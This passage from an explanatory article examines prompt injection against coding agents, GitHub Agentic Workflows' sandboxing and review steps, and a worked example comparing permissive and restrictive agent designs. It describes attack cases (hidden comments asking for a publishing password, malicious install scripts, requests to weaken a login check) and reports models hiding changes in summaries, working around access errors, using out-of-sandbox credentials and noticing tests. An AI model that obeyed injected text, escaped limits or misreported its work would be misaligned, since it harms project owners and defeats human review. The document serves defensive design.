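The fixed benchmarks probably also understate the risk from an attacker who prepares. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants attacked in Gray Swan's competitions, because the attacks are often tailored to those models, which usually score worse. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker can also pay for access to a model and practise tailoring attacks to it.

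Test results may also be getting harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A new release can also be worse than the last in some ways. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI observed a drop in its GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's rules, so this doesn't show that the models became more vulnerable to injected instructions.

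A more cautious model can also do less work. In many runs of the census replay, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, step by step

Agentic Workflows starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the parts of an ordinary CI workflow can all reach the same credentials and files, which is convenient for predictable scripts and dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' text. The system separates those parts:

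1. A developer describes the job in a Markdown file. A compiler turns the file into a GitHub workflow. By default it rejects files that would give the agent write permissions, and it ties reusable actions to exact commits so that nobody can swap them later.
2. When an event occurs, one job checks whether the person who caused it has the required role. Another job cleans the event's text.
3. The agent starts in its own container with read-only access to GitHub. A second container holds the credentials for outside tools, and a third holds the key for the AI model. The agent sends its requests to those containers and never receives the credentials.
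4. A firewall passes the agent's web traffic only to domains on an allowlist.
5. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent writes a proposal to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub while it is running.
6. After the agent stops, software removes known secrets from its output. A second AI model then examines the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code, and ends the workflow if it finds a threat.
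7. Ordinary code discards any action that the developer didn't allow or that exceeds a limit, such as three pull requests per run. Separate jobs carry out what remains, each with only the permission it needs.

The third step addresses a weakness that Guan exploited in Copilot's cloud agent, whose commands could read credentials from other programs on the same machine. Code in the agent's container can't read the model key, but GitHub warns against relying on the container that holds the key to identify who is sending a request. A malicious script might therefore still use the model at the project's expense.

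GitHub supports this design with a threat model but gives no attack success rate. InfoQ (2026) quotes Eddie Aftandilian, head of platform engineering at XBOW, who thinks such guardrails make it possible to use agents in production repositories. This is an informed opinion rather than a test result. Levi's *GitLost*, which got private data out of Agentic Workflows, is better evidence of the design's limits.

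An agent with no credentials and no write access can still copy confidential text it is allowed to read, such as a product plan, into a comment it is allowed to propose. A password scanner wouldn't catch this. The second model might, but it receives the agent's output and the original context, so an injected instruction can reach it too. By default it is also the same kind of model as the agent and may share its weaknesses. The wording of an issue can't change the limit on pull requests, because code enforces that limit by counting them.

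GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine they run on, and many break inside a plain container. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent a mostly read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected folders. Delaying writes until the agent has stopped also slows the work, since the agent can't open a pull request, see that a test failed and fix it in the same run. The project must also maintain an allowlist and pay for the second model.

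### What a person can check

Review before merging is the last chance to stop harmful code, but it can't undo the theft of a password. It works best when the reviewer knows what to expect, for example from the list of planned files in Copilot Workspace. A program could compare the diff with such a list and alert the reviewer to unexpected files.

No one knows how often reviewers catch an injected change. People did badly in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and in Kao and colleagues' test with altered READMEs, but neither group was reviewing a pull request for security.

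The more work agents submit, the harder it is to review carefully. A maintainer with five hours a week can spend 30 minutes on each of ten pull requests, but only six minutes on each of 50. Limiting the number of pull requests therefore gives reviewers more time for each one, as well as protecting the repository. It also makes sense to limit approval fatigue by reserving approval prompts for rare actions with serious consequences, such as running a changed workflow with access to secrets.

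A busy reviewer may read the agent's summary instead of the diff, but an agent that has followed an injected instruction may leave the resulting change out of its summary, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test. Relying on the summary is less risky with newer models. Digital Applied reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But according to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met.

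### Are better models closing the gap?

There is a reasonable case that models are becoming more resistant to injected instructions. In November 2025, attackers given ten attempts got past Opus 4.5's defences 33.6% of the time. The following July, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. The attacks in the two tests probably differed, but that is still a large improvement in eight months. With Anthropic's own safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios, and The Decoder suggests that the model may have solved injection for such agents. If the scenarios were independent, the result would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%.

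The opposing view is that a project should rely only on limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Penligent, a security vendor, summarizes OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as advice to design systems so that a successful manipulation does limited damage. An attacker who tries many projects can also succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

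Models sometimes push past limits with no attacker involved. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to barriers such as access errors by looking for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The trend is good, but withholding a credential is a stronger limit than an error message or a written rule.

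Limits on access can also fail, as GitHub's approval rule did in Khan's attack, but once the vendor fixes the mistake, an attacker can't bring it back by rewording the injected text.

Whether access limits or better models help more depends largely on what the attacker wants. An agent doesn't need a publishing password to add a Spanish menu, so a project can withhold the password and lose nothing. But weakening a login check takes the same permission as any other code change, so no access limit can block it without also blocking useful work. Better models matter most against this kind of attack, where the only other protection is review.

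### The Spanish menu under two designs

Suppose the recipe site's maintainer gives her agent broad permissions. It starts on every new issue and receives the issue's full raw text. It has the site's publishing password and open internet access, and it merges its own changes when the tests pass.

In a restrictive design, the agent starts only when a developer assigns it an issue, and it works from a copy of the issue saved at that moment. It receives no hidden text and no comments from strangers. It has no passwords and can contact only GitHub and one library registry. It can open only one pull request, which a colleague of the developer must approve.

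| What an attacker tries | Permissive design | Restrictive design |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden comment asks for the publishing password | If the model complies, the password leaves before anyone reads the issue | The filter should remove the comment; if it doesn't, the agent has no password to send |
| The visitor changes the issue after the maintainer has read it | The attacker doesn't need this trick, because the agent never waits for her | The agent works from the saved copy |
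| A library's install script searches for passwords | The script finds the password and sends it out | The script runs but finds no password and can't reach the attacker's server |
| A visible sentence asks for a weaker login check | The change goes live if the tests pass | The model may refuse; otherwise only the reviewers can stop it |
| Someone posts 50 bogus issues | The agent runs 50 times at the project's expense | Nothing runs, but the maintainer still has to read the issues |

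If the visitor is honest, the permissive design could put the Spanish menu online within minutes, perhaps while the maintainer is asleep. Under the restrictive design, she has to read the issue, relay the commenters' advice about the switch, and find a colleague to approve the diff. To let the agent use an online translation service, she has to add the service's address to the allowlist, which also gives the agent another place to send text.

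She could let the agent start by itself with little risk beyond wasted runs and extra pull requests, as long as it still had no passwords and couldn't merge. Automatic merging is much harder to justify, because if the model followed the visible request about the login check, only the tests could stop the change from being merged.
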